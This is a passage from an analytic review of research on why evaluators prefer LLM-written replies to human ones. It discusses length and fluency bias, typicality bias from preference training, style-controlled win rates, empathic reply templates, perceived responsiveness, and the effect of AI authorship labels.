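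An LLM trained with such a reward model may therefore write more than its readers want. Some of the extra length could lose it votes, and evaluators might prefer its replies despite the padding. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested padding mainly in answers to questions, where extra words waste the reader's time. Extra words might suggest effort in a reply to someone who has shared a poem or had a bad day.

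Formatting can't explain much of the preference in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, because the instructions to be brief left the LLMs little room for lists, headings or bold text. Formatting could matter more in comparisons of long medical answers or advice.

### Confidence and fluency

There is less evidence that a confident tone helps. Termignon and colleagues, who run a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, warn that more confident replies may win even when the information is no better. They do not estimate the size of this possible bias in their data. Confidence is also unlikely to explain the preference in polite feedback, because the LLMs hedged their praise more than people did.

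Fluency, meaning how smoothly a text reads, is a more likely explanation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and LLMs judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. This would favor LLMs, which rarely make grammatical mistakes, over people who type quickly for a small fee. The size of that advantage in a given comparison depends on how many mistakes the human writers made and whether the researchers corrected them first.

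### Familiar wording

People may also prefer text close to what they expect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls evaluators' tendency to favor conventional text "typicality bias."

They measured how typical a reply is by the probability that a base model, an LLM that has not yet had preference training, would write it. "I'm so sorry for your loss" has a high probability after news of a death, while an unusual metaphor has a low one. They expressed a reply's score as

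r = r_true + α × ln(probability of the reply) + noise

where r_true is the reply's actual usefulness. If α is above zero, evaluators give typical replies extra credit.

Typical replies may also be better. To partly control for this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness score, then tested whether the more typical reply tended to score higher for helpfulness. They measured typicality by the average log probability per token, so that long replies would not count as less typical just because they contain more tokens.

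The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival, meaning that its tokens were on average about 1.8 times as probable, won about 59% of the time.

On this scale, typicality alone would produce Zhao and Hawkins's 66% only if the LLMs' replies were usually almost two standard deviations more typical than the human ones. That would be a large difference, but a smaller one could explain part of the preference.

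Replies matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone, all of which might affect both helpfulness and probability. Typicality was the only predictor in the analysis of these pairs, so length could also have contributed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found weaker evidence in four other datasets, where the chosen reply was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. Most of those datasets lacked separate correctness scores, and GPT-4 made the choices in one of them.

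If labelers do favor typical text, preference training makes LLMs more conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that among equally useful replies, the trained LLM's probability for each one is proportional to

π_old^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose two equally good replies have probabilities of 60% and 40% before training. If γ is 2, their new probabilities are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, or 69% and 31%. If γ is 5, the more typical reply has a probability of 88%. In one of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' examples, an LLM told the same joke about a flat tire all five times they asked for a joke about cars.

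This repetition does little to lower an LLM's win rate in most blind comparisons, because evaluators see only one of its replies to each prompt and can't tell that it would have written nearly the same thing to anyone else. Human writers produce a wider range of replies, and evaluators may reject the odd ones. An LLM that always gives the safe answer could therefore have a higher win rate than a group of people whose best replies are better than anything it writes.

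*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some LLMs, on some datasets, are more varied than the text they are supposed to match. It also cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety during the imitation stage, before preference training begins. But the LLMs in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment do fit the idea that LLMs write conventionally, since their politeness followed more regular patterns than people's did.

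### Adjusting a win rate for style

Researchers can estimate the effect of length and formatting without rewriting any replies. The method, known as style control, adds these features to the Bradley-Terry model. For a comparison between an LLM and a person, a simple version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(LLM's length / human's length) + c × (difference in formatting)

where P is the probability that the LLM's reply wins. A regression estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from many comparisons. When the two replies have the same length and formatting, the last two terms are zero, so *a* alone gives the adjusted win rate.

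In an invented example, neither side uses formatting, and an LLM wins 70% of comparisons with replies 1.5 times as long as the human ones. The left side of the regression is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If the regression estimates *b* at 0.56, length contributes 0.56 × ln 1.5 = 0.23. That leaves 0.62 for *a*, which corresponds to a win rate of 65% at equal length.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied this method to a popular website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The chatbots' ranking changed when they controlled for length and Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which isn't a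 feature of the text but can affect which answer users prefer.

These rankings compare LLMs with each other, so they show that style affects votes but not how much of an LLM's lead over people comes from style. The same regression works for human replies if researchers record the features of both the human and the LLM replies.

### When length carries content

Style control can remove some of the effect of content. The LLM's reply about Jenny's poem, for example, is longer than the human one partly because it names something to improve. If evaluators prefer the reply because it is specific, and specific replies are usually longer, some of that preference will appear in the regression as an effect of length.

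In Stiennon and colleagues' study of news summaries, labelers rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summaries at 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer. The researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length seemed to account for about four-fifths of the difference. But the researchers also read 20 cases in which labelers had strongly favored the three sentences, and found that 13 of the human summaries left out a key point. Those summaries were written for readers who could already see the headline. Labelers therefore preferred the longer text at least partly because it contained information they needed.

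An adjustment for length can also remove too little. If LLM replies have a warmer tone that the regression doesn't measure, the effect of that tone stays in *a* and looks like better content. But adding tone to the regression may remove some of the effect of quality, because the two may go together. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) acknowledges this problem with its adjustment for positive sentiment. The distinction between style and content is especially doubtful for polite feedback, because tact is part of the task.

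The regression also needs human and LLM replies to overlap in length. If every LLM reply had 26 words and every human reply had 12, the regression could not separate *a* from *b*, because the data would fit equally well whether evaluators cared only about length or only about who wrote the reply. The more long human replies and short LLM replies there are, the less the adjusted win rate depends on the formula.

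### How much of the lead survives at equal length?

Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit post summaries provides the best estimate of the effect of length. They limited differences in length by keeping only posts whose human summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their models still learned to write longer summaries than people did, because labelers preferred longer ones. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a regression with the source of each summary and the logarithm of the length ratio. At equal length, the largest preference-trained model's win rate against the human summaries was about 65%, some 5 points lower than before the adjustment. About three-quarters of its 20-point lead over chance remained.

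Length explained somewhat more of the benefit of preference training, about a third of the gap between the largest preference-trained model and a same-sized model trained only to imitate human summaries.

An LLM may have no lead over better writers. The freelance writers hired by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, for example, tied with a model whose news summaries were about as long as theirs. The human writers in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment were Reddit users adding a quick summary to their own posts, so the 65% may partly reflect how little effort they made.

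Both experiments involved summaries, so neither shows how much of the preference for LLMs in polite feedback or emotional support would remain after adjusting for length. Zhao and Hawkins have not published a length-adjusted win rate, but it is possible to calculate how strong the effect of length would have to be to explain the whole 66%. If the LLMs' replies were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones, *b* would have to be about 1.6, meaning that a reply twice as long as its rival would win 76% of the time on length alone. If the LLMs' replies were typically twice as long, a reply twice as long as its rival would need to win only 66% of the time on length alone.

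## Do evaluators reward particular moves, or the attention a reply conveys?

Length seems to explain only part of why evaluators prefer LLMs' replies to human ones, so evaluators must also be responding to what the replies say. LLMs may have learned which moves people like, such as expressing sympathy or giving advice, and when to make them. Another explanation is that evaluators may prefer a reply because its writer seems to understand the recipient, take their feelings seriously and care about them, an impression psychologists call perceived responsiveness.

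### A template for empathic replies

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* provides the most detailed evidence for the strategic explanation. Gueorguieva and colleagues divided supportive replies into phrases and sorted them into ten kinds of move, which they call tactics. The invented examples below respond to someone whose sister has stopped taking their calls.

| Tactic | Example | Letter in the template |
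|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry." | X |
| Paraphrasing | "You've been calling your sister for weeks." | P |
| Validation | "That would hurt anyone." | V |
| Advice | "You could write her a short letter." | A |
| Information | "A letter gives people time to think." | I |
| Empowerment | "You've been very patient." | E |
| Reappraisal | "This silence may not last." | R |
| Self-disclosure | "My brother once did this to me." | – |
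| Questioning | "What happened when you last spoke?" | – |
| Assistance | "Call me if you want to talk." | – |

In Study 1, human coders labeled 290 replies by hired writers and 303 by three LLMs, all to posts from Reddit. In Study 2, an LLM labeled 1,000 Reddit comments and 2,962 replies by newer LLMs to the same posts. The researchers then searched the Study 1 data for a sequence of tactics that would fit as many replies as possible and cover as much of each reply as possible. They arrived at this template:

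`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

A question mark means a step is optional. Square brackets mean any of the enclosed tactics will do, and a plus sign means one or more of them in any order. A short reply also matches if it ends after the first `[AIP]+` or any later step.

This short reply fits the template: "I'm so sorry. You've been calling your sister for weeks. That would hurt anyone. You could write her a short letter, which would give her time to think. This silence may not last. If she doesn't answer, try again in a month." It opens with an emotional expression (X), then paraphrases (P) and validates (V). The suggestion of a letter is advice (A), and the reason for it is information (I). The hope that the silence will end is a reappraisal (R), and the last sentence is advice again. The sequence XPVAIRA matches the template up to the second `[AIP]+`. If the writer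 added "My brother once did this to me" anywhere, the reply would no longer match.

The table gives the share of replies that matched the opening (the template up to the first `[AIP]+`) and the share that matched the whole template:

| Writers | Opening | Whole template |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: hired writers | 61% | 40% |
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% |
| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% |
| Study 1: Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% |
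| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 72% | 69% |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 62% | 60% |

In the LLM replies that matched, the template covered 81% to 92% of the sequence of tactics on average. Study 2 is the fairer test because the researchers settled on the template before applying it to these replies. The labels are less reliable. The LLM's labeling scored 0.70 overall against the human coders', on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

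The template is also looser than it looks, because the steps after the opening don't restrict the order of the seven tactics that have a letter. These steps alternate between two sets, `[AIP]` and `[VXER]`, which together contain all seven, so any sequence of those tactics can be divided into runs from one set and runs from the other. The steps exclude only self-disclosure, questions and offers of help, so a reply matches if it begins in the right way and then avoids those three tactics, at least until the template ends.

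This explains the pattern in the table. In Study 1 the LLMs never disclosed personal experiences and rarely asked questions or offered help, so nearly all of their replies that matched the opening also matched the rest. The hired writers used those tactics more often, and their figure fell 21 points between the two columns. Most Reddit comments did not match the opening. The study is good evidence that LLMs begin their replies in similar ways and avoid the same few moves, but weaker evidence that they follow a fixed order throughout.

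### Hired writers and Reddit commenters

The two groups of people differed from each other about as much as people differed from LLMs. The 27 hired writers had degrees in psychology or a related field, charged $18 to $30 an hour, and were told to write as a close friend and give the best empathic response they could. They paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%. The LLMs did both slightly more often, and each LLM's use of the ten tactics correlated with the hired writers' at 0.94 or higher.

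The Reddit comments were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words on each post. Commenters described their own experiences in 68% of them, compared with 17% of the hired writers' replies. The two human groups' use of the tactics correlated at only 0.37. One likely reason is that the commenters, unlike the hired writers, chose which posts to answer.

Some hired writers may have used AI, since the researchers removed only the obvious cases, but this would not change the comparison much. If AI had written 10% of the hired writers' replies, and those replies matched as often as the LLMs' own, the match rate for the rest would be 35% instead of 40%.

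### Does the template raise ratings?

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that LLMs succeed because they have learned a well-liked template, but they did not test whether replies that match it get higher ratings. They collected empathy ratings only in Study 1, and their analysis predicted each rating from who wrote the reply, not from its tactics. Their results show that LLMs use the template and get high ratings, but both could be true even if the template had no effect on ratings.

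Neither length nor the number of different tactics in a reply can explain why raters found both LLMs' replies more empathic than the hired writers'. The writers' replies averaged 234 words, as many as GPT-4 Turbo's and far more than Llama 3.1's 147. The number of different tactics averaged between 5.1 and 5.5 for every source.

About 86% of the LLMs' replies matched the template, compared with 40% of the hired writers', a gap of 46 percentage points. The LLMs' average rating was 0.46 points higher on a five-point scale. For the template alone to explain that difference, replies that matched it would have to be rated a full point higher than replies that didn't (0.46/0.46). The researchers could check this by comparing the ratings of the hired writers' replies that matched the template (about 117) with those of the other 173. If the ratings were similar, the template would probably explain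 little of the LLMs' advantage.

There is some evidence that people can become more empathic without using the template. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people each held three short text conversations with an LLM that played someone in distress, for example after losing a job. Between conversations, an LLM coach gave some of them feedback. This raised their empathy scores by 0.98 standard deviations, but the template's opening was no more common in their third conversation (12.6%) than in their first (13.0%).

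The coach also discouraged unsolicited advice, because researchers on supportive communication generally consider such advice a mistake. All three LLMs in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study gave advice in at least 89% of their replies and still got high ratings. Either raters don't mind advice in a written reply to a stranger, or they like the rest of the reply enough to overlook it. GPT-4o both coached the participants and scored their conversations, which weakens the coaching result, because some of the improvement may reflect that LLM's own criteria for empathy.

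### Fewer strategies, but more wins

Human raters preferred LLM replies more often than human ones in *HEART* (2026), though LLMs would be at a disadvantage if evaluators valued variety for its own sake. The study compared 16 LLMs with people who continued the same 300 conversations about emotional problems. Raters chose the LLM's reply 46.8% of the time and the human's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the LLMs won 57% of the time, an average that includes some weak models.

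The researchers classified the replies using 15 counseling strategies. In human replies, the most common strategy appeared 60 percentage points more often than the least common. In replies from the four main LLM families, the gap was 71 to 80 points, because the models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement.

In 20 of the conversations, the person seeking support was angry, skeptical or unwilling to accept help. In these, even the leading LLMs only matched the average human. Human responders were more likely to acknowledge the tension or set a boundary, while the LLMs tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations. Twenty conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that evaluators prefer the LLMs' usual strategies only when they suit the situation. *HEART* also has a commercial interest behind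 it, because some of its researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which makes one of the highest-ranked models.

### Perceived responsiveness

Ovsyannikova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the social explanation, from four experiments with 556 participants in total. Evaluators who weren't told who wrote the replies preferred GPT-4's to the screened crowd workers' 68% of the time, and to those of volunteers from a Toronto crisis hotline 74% of the time.

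The hotline volunteers' training did not give them an advantage over the crowd workers. In a direct comparison, participants found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than the crowd workers' and had no preference for either group's. The volunteers had trained for telephone calls, where they can use their tone of voice to show that they are listening.

In all four experiments, GPT-4's lead in compassion was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the first, the lead was 0.85 points on a five-point scale for bad experiences and 0.32 for good ones. Both explanations can account for this. Condolence, validation and advice suit bad news better than good news, but people also tend to think of compassion as a response to suffering.

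The fourth experiment measured perceived responsiveness directly. Its 58 participants compared GPT-4's replies with the hotline volunteers' and rated how much each reply conveyed understanding, validation and caring. GPT-4's replies scored higher, by 0.24 points for understanding, 0.30 for validation and 0.55 for caring. Because the participants knew which replies an AI had written, they were presumably rating how much care the words expressed, not whether the writer felt any.

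The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether responsiveness explained GPT-4's lead in compassion. The analysis splits the lead into an indirect part, which goes along with higher responsiveness ratings, and a direct part, which remains when responsiveness is held constant. The total lead was 0.50 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the indirect part ran from 0.18 to 0.39, or about a third to four-fifths of the lead. The direct part was still statistically significant, so the researchers call the result partial mediation.

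### Why a good impression could produce the same result

The analysis can't establish that responsiveness causes higher compassion ratings, because the same people rated both. If they liked a reply, they may have given it high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

A halo effect alone can produce partial mediation. Suppose that participants form one general impression of each reply, and that GPT-4's replies make an impression 0.50 points better. Ratings of responsiveness and compassion each consist of this impression plus random error, and neither rating affects the other. If the impression accounts for 60% of the variance in responsiveness ratings among replies from the same source, the analysis will attribute 60% of GPT-4's lead in compassion, or 0.30 points, to an indirect effect through responsiveness. The other 0.20 will appear as a direct effect. The published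 results look much like this, even though responsiveness has no effect on compassion in the example.

Having one group rate responsiveness and another rate compassion would solve only part of the problem. One person's goodwill could no longer raise both ratings, but a fluent, well-organized reply could still impress both groups.

The two ratings also overlap in meaning. Participants rated compassion partly by whether a reply reflected the emotional state in the prompt, and responsiveness partly by whether it expressed understanding and empathy, so a reply that scored high on one was unlikely to score low on the other.

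The responsiveness questions were also about particular moves. Understanding included paraphrasing the person's experience and asking about it, validation included agreeing with the person, and caring included offering support. Gueorguieva and colleagues count most of these as tactics. So even if the mediation is real, it may show that people find replies compassionate when they contain certain moves, which restates the strategic explanation.

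### When no single component predicts the choice

In a follow-up to the coaching experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested what people prefer when humans wrote all the supportive messages. They showed 150 raters ten pairs of conversations each and asked which conversation in each pair would make someone feel more heard. An LLM had already scored the conversations on six components. The total score rose for encouraging the other person to say more, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding, and fell for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions.

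The larger the difference in total score between two conversations, the more often raters chose the higher-scoring one. They chose it 51% of the time when the difference was one point, which is about chance, 73% when it was five, and 93% when it was ten. But when the researchers replaced the total with the six separate scores, none of the six significantly predicted whether the raters would agree with the LLM.

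The total is only the sum of the six scores and can't measure anything beyond them, so this isn't good evidence that people judge a conversation as a whole. A more likely reason is that the components tend to occur together. Supporters who validate emotions probably also demonstrate understanding, which makes it hard to tell which of the two the raters liked.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. In the analysis of the total score, each extra point raised the log odds of a choice by 0.144, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the effect was about seven standard errors from zero. Suppose all six components matter equally and vary equally, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error for each component would then be six times as large, or 0.12. An effect of 0.144 would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero, which isn't significant. If the components were unrelated,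 the same effect would be almost three standard errors from zero, and the researchers would probably have detected it.

The result suggests that no single component dominates and that raters respond to a combination of them. This is consistent with Zhao and Hawkins's null result for politeness strategies, but neither finding shows that the strategies don't matter.

### Different tasks and readers reward different qualities

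Evaluators don't always value warmth most. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) had an LLM write arguments to convince a climate change skeptic. They told it to give each argument one social quality, such as knowledge, trust, status (showing admiration or gratitude) or emotional support (being friendly, caring and encouraging). Crowd workers then chose the more convincing argument in each pair.

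Arguments based on knowledge did best by far, followed by those that conveyed status, trust and support. Arguments that emphasized conflict or a shared group identity did worst. Because the researchers chose in advance which quality each argument should convey, they didn't need the same people to rate both that quality and the argument's persuasiveness. But each instruction could also change other things about an argument, including its length, and the more persuasive kinds tended to be longer. None of the arguments were written by people, so the experiment shows which qualities crowd workers find convincing, but not why they might prefer an LLM to a person.

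Arguments that the LLM wrote without special instructions also did well with the crowd workers, probably because they closely resembled the knowledge-based ones. So when the goal is to persuade, an LLM's default style already contains much of what evaluators reward.

Readers' priorities also vary between online communities. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, trained a model to predict which of two Reddit comments had received more net votes. The model used nine attributes of style, such as politeness, humor and empathy, and ten of values, such as tradition and achievement. Supportiveness carried the most weight in a forum for people raised by narcissists, and sarcasm carried the most in a forum for stories about obeying orders to the letter.

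Yet the attributes improved the predictions only slightly. Across 45 communities, the model was right 83.7% of the time using the text and information about timing, and 84.9% with the attributes added. Perhaps votes depend on qualities that the 19 attributes leave out, or perhaps the model could already detect the attributes in the text. Predicting votes from the 19 attributes alone would help distinguish these possibilities, but Li and colleagues do not report that test.

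A preference can be highly predictable even if each attribute is only weakly related to it. In the AskHistorians community, where readers expect thorough answers, verbosity was among the most heavily weighted attributes, but its correlation with votes was only 0.12. The full model still predicted votes there with 91.6% accuracy.

### What would show that the whole reply matters beyond its parts?

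The strategic and social explanations are compatible, since attention has to show in the words. In the coaching experiment, participants reported after their conversations that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" in 87% of cases, while the LLM judge gave those ratings to only 9% of the conversations. Participants' self-reported general empathy was almost unrelated to their scores. Kumar and colleagues conclude that many people feel empathy but fail to express it. If so, human replies may lose partly because their writers' care doesn't show in what they write.

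It is unclear whether a list of moves captures what makes a reply seem caring. The person whose sister has stopped answering could also have been sent this reply: "I'm so sorry. You've been having a hard time. That would upset anyone. You could talk to someone, which helps many people. Things may get better. If they don't, try something new." It has the same sequence of tactics as the earlier reply, XPVAIRA, but it could be sent to almost anyone. If evaluators preferred the earlier reply, the sequence would not fully explain their preference.

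That wouldn't show that the whole reply matters beyond its parts, because researchers could add specificity to their list. They would need to find that the parts' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that adding an accurate paraphrase to a plain reply gives it a 60% win rate over the original, and that adding validation does the same. Each raises the log odds of winning by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the effects add, a reply with both should have log odds of 0.81 and beat the plain reply 69% of the time. A win rate of 80% would mean that the two together have a larger effect than that sum, perhaps because validation seems sincere only when the writer has clearly understood the problem.

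Even then, the cause might be a particular combination of moves. Stronger evidence for the social explanation would come from replies that give the same impression of attention through different moves. One might paraphrase and validate, while another asks a single well-chosen question. Imagine that separate readers found the two equally attentive, and that evaluators chose them equally often and preferred them to replies that made the same moves but seemed less attentive. The impression would then predict the choice better than the moves do.

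## Do evaluators prefer replies that seem human?

Whether a reply sounds human, whether evaluators believe a person wrote it, and whether they prefer it are separate questions. When people compare replies from chatbots, the ones they choose sound slightly less human on average than the ones they reject. Yet people usually rate a text more highly if they believe a person wrote it. LLM replies therefore win blind comparisons without sounding especially human, and they lose part of their lead when evaluators learn the source.

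### How human a text sounds

Some sentences are much more likely to come from a person than from a manual or a machine. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, turned this idea into a measure of human-like tone called HumT. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and after "It said". The score of a text *s* is

HumT(*s*) = ln [(P(He said *s*) + P(She said *s*)) / P(It said *s*)]

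For "Hello!", GPT-2 estimates the probabilities of "He said Hello!", "She said Hello!" and "It said Hello!". If these were 3, 3 and 2 in a billion (invented figures), the ratio of "he" and "she" together to "it" would be 6 to 2, and the score would be ln 3, or about 1.1. The real score is also above zero, because people say hello much more often than things do in GPT-2's training text. A piece of computer code scores below zero.

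To check HumT, four students who knew the project labeled texts by whether they seemed to come from a human-like source. The students largely agreed, and the texts they labeled human-like had higher HumT scores on average. High-scoring texts use more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language, while low-scoring texts use longer words and more analytical language.

Cheng and colleagues measured other social impressions by changing the phrases in front of the text. They compared phrases such as "My friend said" with "The stranger said" for social closeness, and verbs such as "demanded" with "asked" for status. In LLM outputs, HumT correlated positively with closeness (0.87), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45), and negatively with status (−0.80). Texts that sound human by this measure also tend to sound friendly and deferential. The correlations may be inflated, because the same model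 calculated all the scores from similar phrases.

HumT measures only tone, and it reflects the American English that GPT-2 mostly learned from. It also uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so the score depends heavily on whether the opening is friendly and is unaffected by a personal remark in the fourth paragraph.

### Do people choose the more human-sounding reply?

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets, most of them comparing replies from LLMs. In all five, the preferred replies had a lower average score than the rejected ones. The difference was largest in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people in 75 countries, often about contested issues. There the average was 0.08 for rejected replies and 0.04 for preferred ones. Since e^0.04 / e^0.08 = 0.96, the preferred replies were about 4% less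 human-like by this measure. In the other four datasets, the difference was only 1% or 2%.

Greetings were an exception. When a PRISM user only said hello, the preferred replies scored 3% higher than the rejected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most people presumably prefer a friendly reply to a curt one.

LLM replies also sound less human than people's replies to the same prompts, scoring about 4% lower in one dataset and 1% lower in another. But evaluators may prefer the LLM replies for reasons other than tone. In one of the printed examples, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply begins, "No problem, I can help you with that!" The preferred one begins to explain how, so it is less chatty but also answers the question. In other examples, the preferred reply came from a stronger model, such as GPT-4 against Falcon-40B.

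The researchers also changed the tone directly by training a version of Llama 3 to write in a less human-like way. Annotators then compared its replies with the original model's for 500 prompts. They preferred the less human-like replies for 40% of the prompts and the original ones for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The annotators' comments suggest that opposing reactions partly cancelled out. Some liked the original model because it was friendly, and others found the new replies clearer and more to the point. One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", because an AI doesn't feel anything. That objection depends on knowing that an AI wrote the reply, so the same evaluator might take the apology as sincere in a blind comparison with human replies.

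The pattern also doesn't hold for human writing. In a dataset of persuasive arguments that Cheng and colleagues examined, the human arguments sounded more human than the LLMs' and were more persuasive on average. Cheng and colleagues also note that people favor more empathetic language in emotional support, which their general-purpose datasets do not focus on. Their results are most informative about requests for information, where pleasantries delay the answer, and are weak evidence about feedback on a poem or replies to someone in distress, where the writer is supposed to be warm.

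### What happens when evaluators learn the source

Evaluators may not think about AI unless researchers raise the possibility. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared moral judgments by people and by an AI. When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, only seven participants (2.5%) guessed that some came from an AI, and most thought undergraduates had written them. Experiments with labels show that evaluators respond differently when they know the source.

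*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "Why do bugs fly into lights?" Each of 846 participants saw up to five questions, each with one human answer and one LLM answer, and about half of the participants also saw labels showing which was which. Participants chose the LLM's answer 71% of the time without labels and 67% of the time with them. They therefore still favored LLM answers when they knew the source, contrary to the paper's full title, which ends "until they know it's AI".

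Even the 4-point drop is uncertain. It is about 2.4 standard errors if every choice was independent, and less after accounting for each person making several choices. The published regression doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it grouped the errors by gender, which gives too few groups to estimate the standard errors reliably.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared human and LLM versions of news summaries, persuasive paragraphs, and introductions to Wikipedia articles. The LLMs had rephrased the Wikipedia introductions. Some workers saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels, with the LLM's text marked "Human Generated" and the human text marked "AI Generated".

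The table shows how often evaluators chose the AI's text in these two studies and in the experiments on empathy by Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

| Task | Source | AI's win rate without labels | AI's win rate with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* | 71% | 67% |
| Empathy, against crowd workers | Ovsyannikova and colleagues | 68% | 57% |
| Empathy, against crisis responders | Ovsyannikova and colleagues | 74% | 62% |
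| Rephrasing | Zhu and colleagues | 51% | 35% |
| News summaries | Zhu and colleagues | 55% | 39% |
| Persuasion | Zhu and colleagues | 51% | 36% |

True labels lowered the AI's win rate by 4 to 16 points in every case. Whether the AI still won depended mainly on how far ahead it had been without them.

Swapping the labels lets us separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. For rephrasing, evaluators chose the human text 64.8% of the time (odds of 1.84) when it was correctly labeled and 31.6% of the time (odds of 0.46) when it was labeled "AI Generated". Suppose that labeling one text "Human Generated" and the other "AI Generated" multiplies the first text's odds of winning by *k*, and that swapping the labels divides its original odds by *k*. Then *k*² = 1.84 / 0.46, so *k* is 2.0. Between two equally good texts, the one with the human label would win about 67% of the time.

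The same calculation gives 69% for summaries and 66% for persuasion. The effect of a human label in this experiment was thus about as large as the LLMs' advantage in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment on polite feedback.

The setting may have exaggerated the label's effect. With the two labels side by side, the source was the most obvious difference between the texts, and workers could guess what the researchers were studying. A worker in a hurry could also rely on the label instead of reading the texts.

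### A bonus for people or a penalty for AI?

Separate ratings can show whether a label helps the human text or harms the AI one, whereas either effect would change the win rate in the same way if evaluators chose between the two. For *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), ten professionals at a large consulting firm and GPT-4 wrote short advertisements and campaign messages. Each of 1,203 participants rated texts produced in only one way, so nobody compared a human text with an AI one.

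Without labels, participants rated their satisfaction with GPT-4's texts at 5.29 out of 7 on average, and with the professionals' texts at 4.93. When told that a human expert had written a text, they rated it 0.09 points higher and said they would pay about 20% more for it. When told that an AI had written it, they rated it 0.05 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. With labels, GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.36 points to roughly 0.2.

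Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favor human work rather than dislike AI work. Their evidence that people favor human work is good, but their evidence that people don't dislike AI work is weaker. The 0.05-point drop under the AI label has a p-value of 0.35, which implies a standard error of about 0.05. The label's true effect could therefore be anything from a drop of 0.15 points to a small gain, and a penalty as large as the 0.09-point bonus for human work is well within that range.

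Other results suggest that readers can rate a reply lower even when they believe an AI only helped write it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers who thought a doctor had written the advice with an AI's help rated it no more empathic or reliable than did readers who thought an AI had written it alone. Both groups rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than did readers who thought a person had written it alone.

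Readers also rate creative writing lower when they are told that AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the typical experiment, everyone read poems or stories by ChatGPT, but some participants believed that a person had written them. Telling readers about the AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news page from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

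AI stories had an advantage of about that size in a study by Sears and Weisberg. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that 1,682 participants rated AI stories 6% higher for quality than human ones and found them 8% more engaging. The preference was stronger when readers wrongly believed that a person had written the AI story. If the two percentages are comparable, correctly labeling a story as AI-written would remove most of its lead.

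Recipients also react to labels. Yin and colleagues (2024) studied whether people felt heard after receiving a reply. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human ones did, but participants felt more heard when they believed that a person had replied. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both, so the effect of the AI label roughly offset the advantage of the AI's better wording.

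### When readers take an AI's poem for a person's

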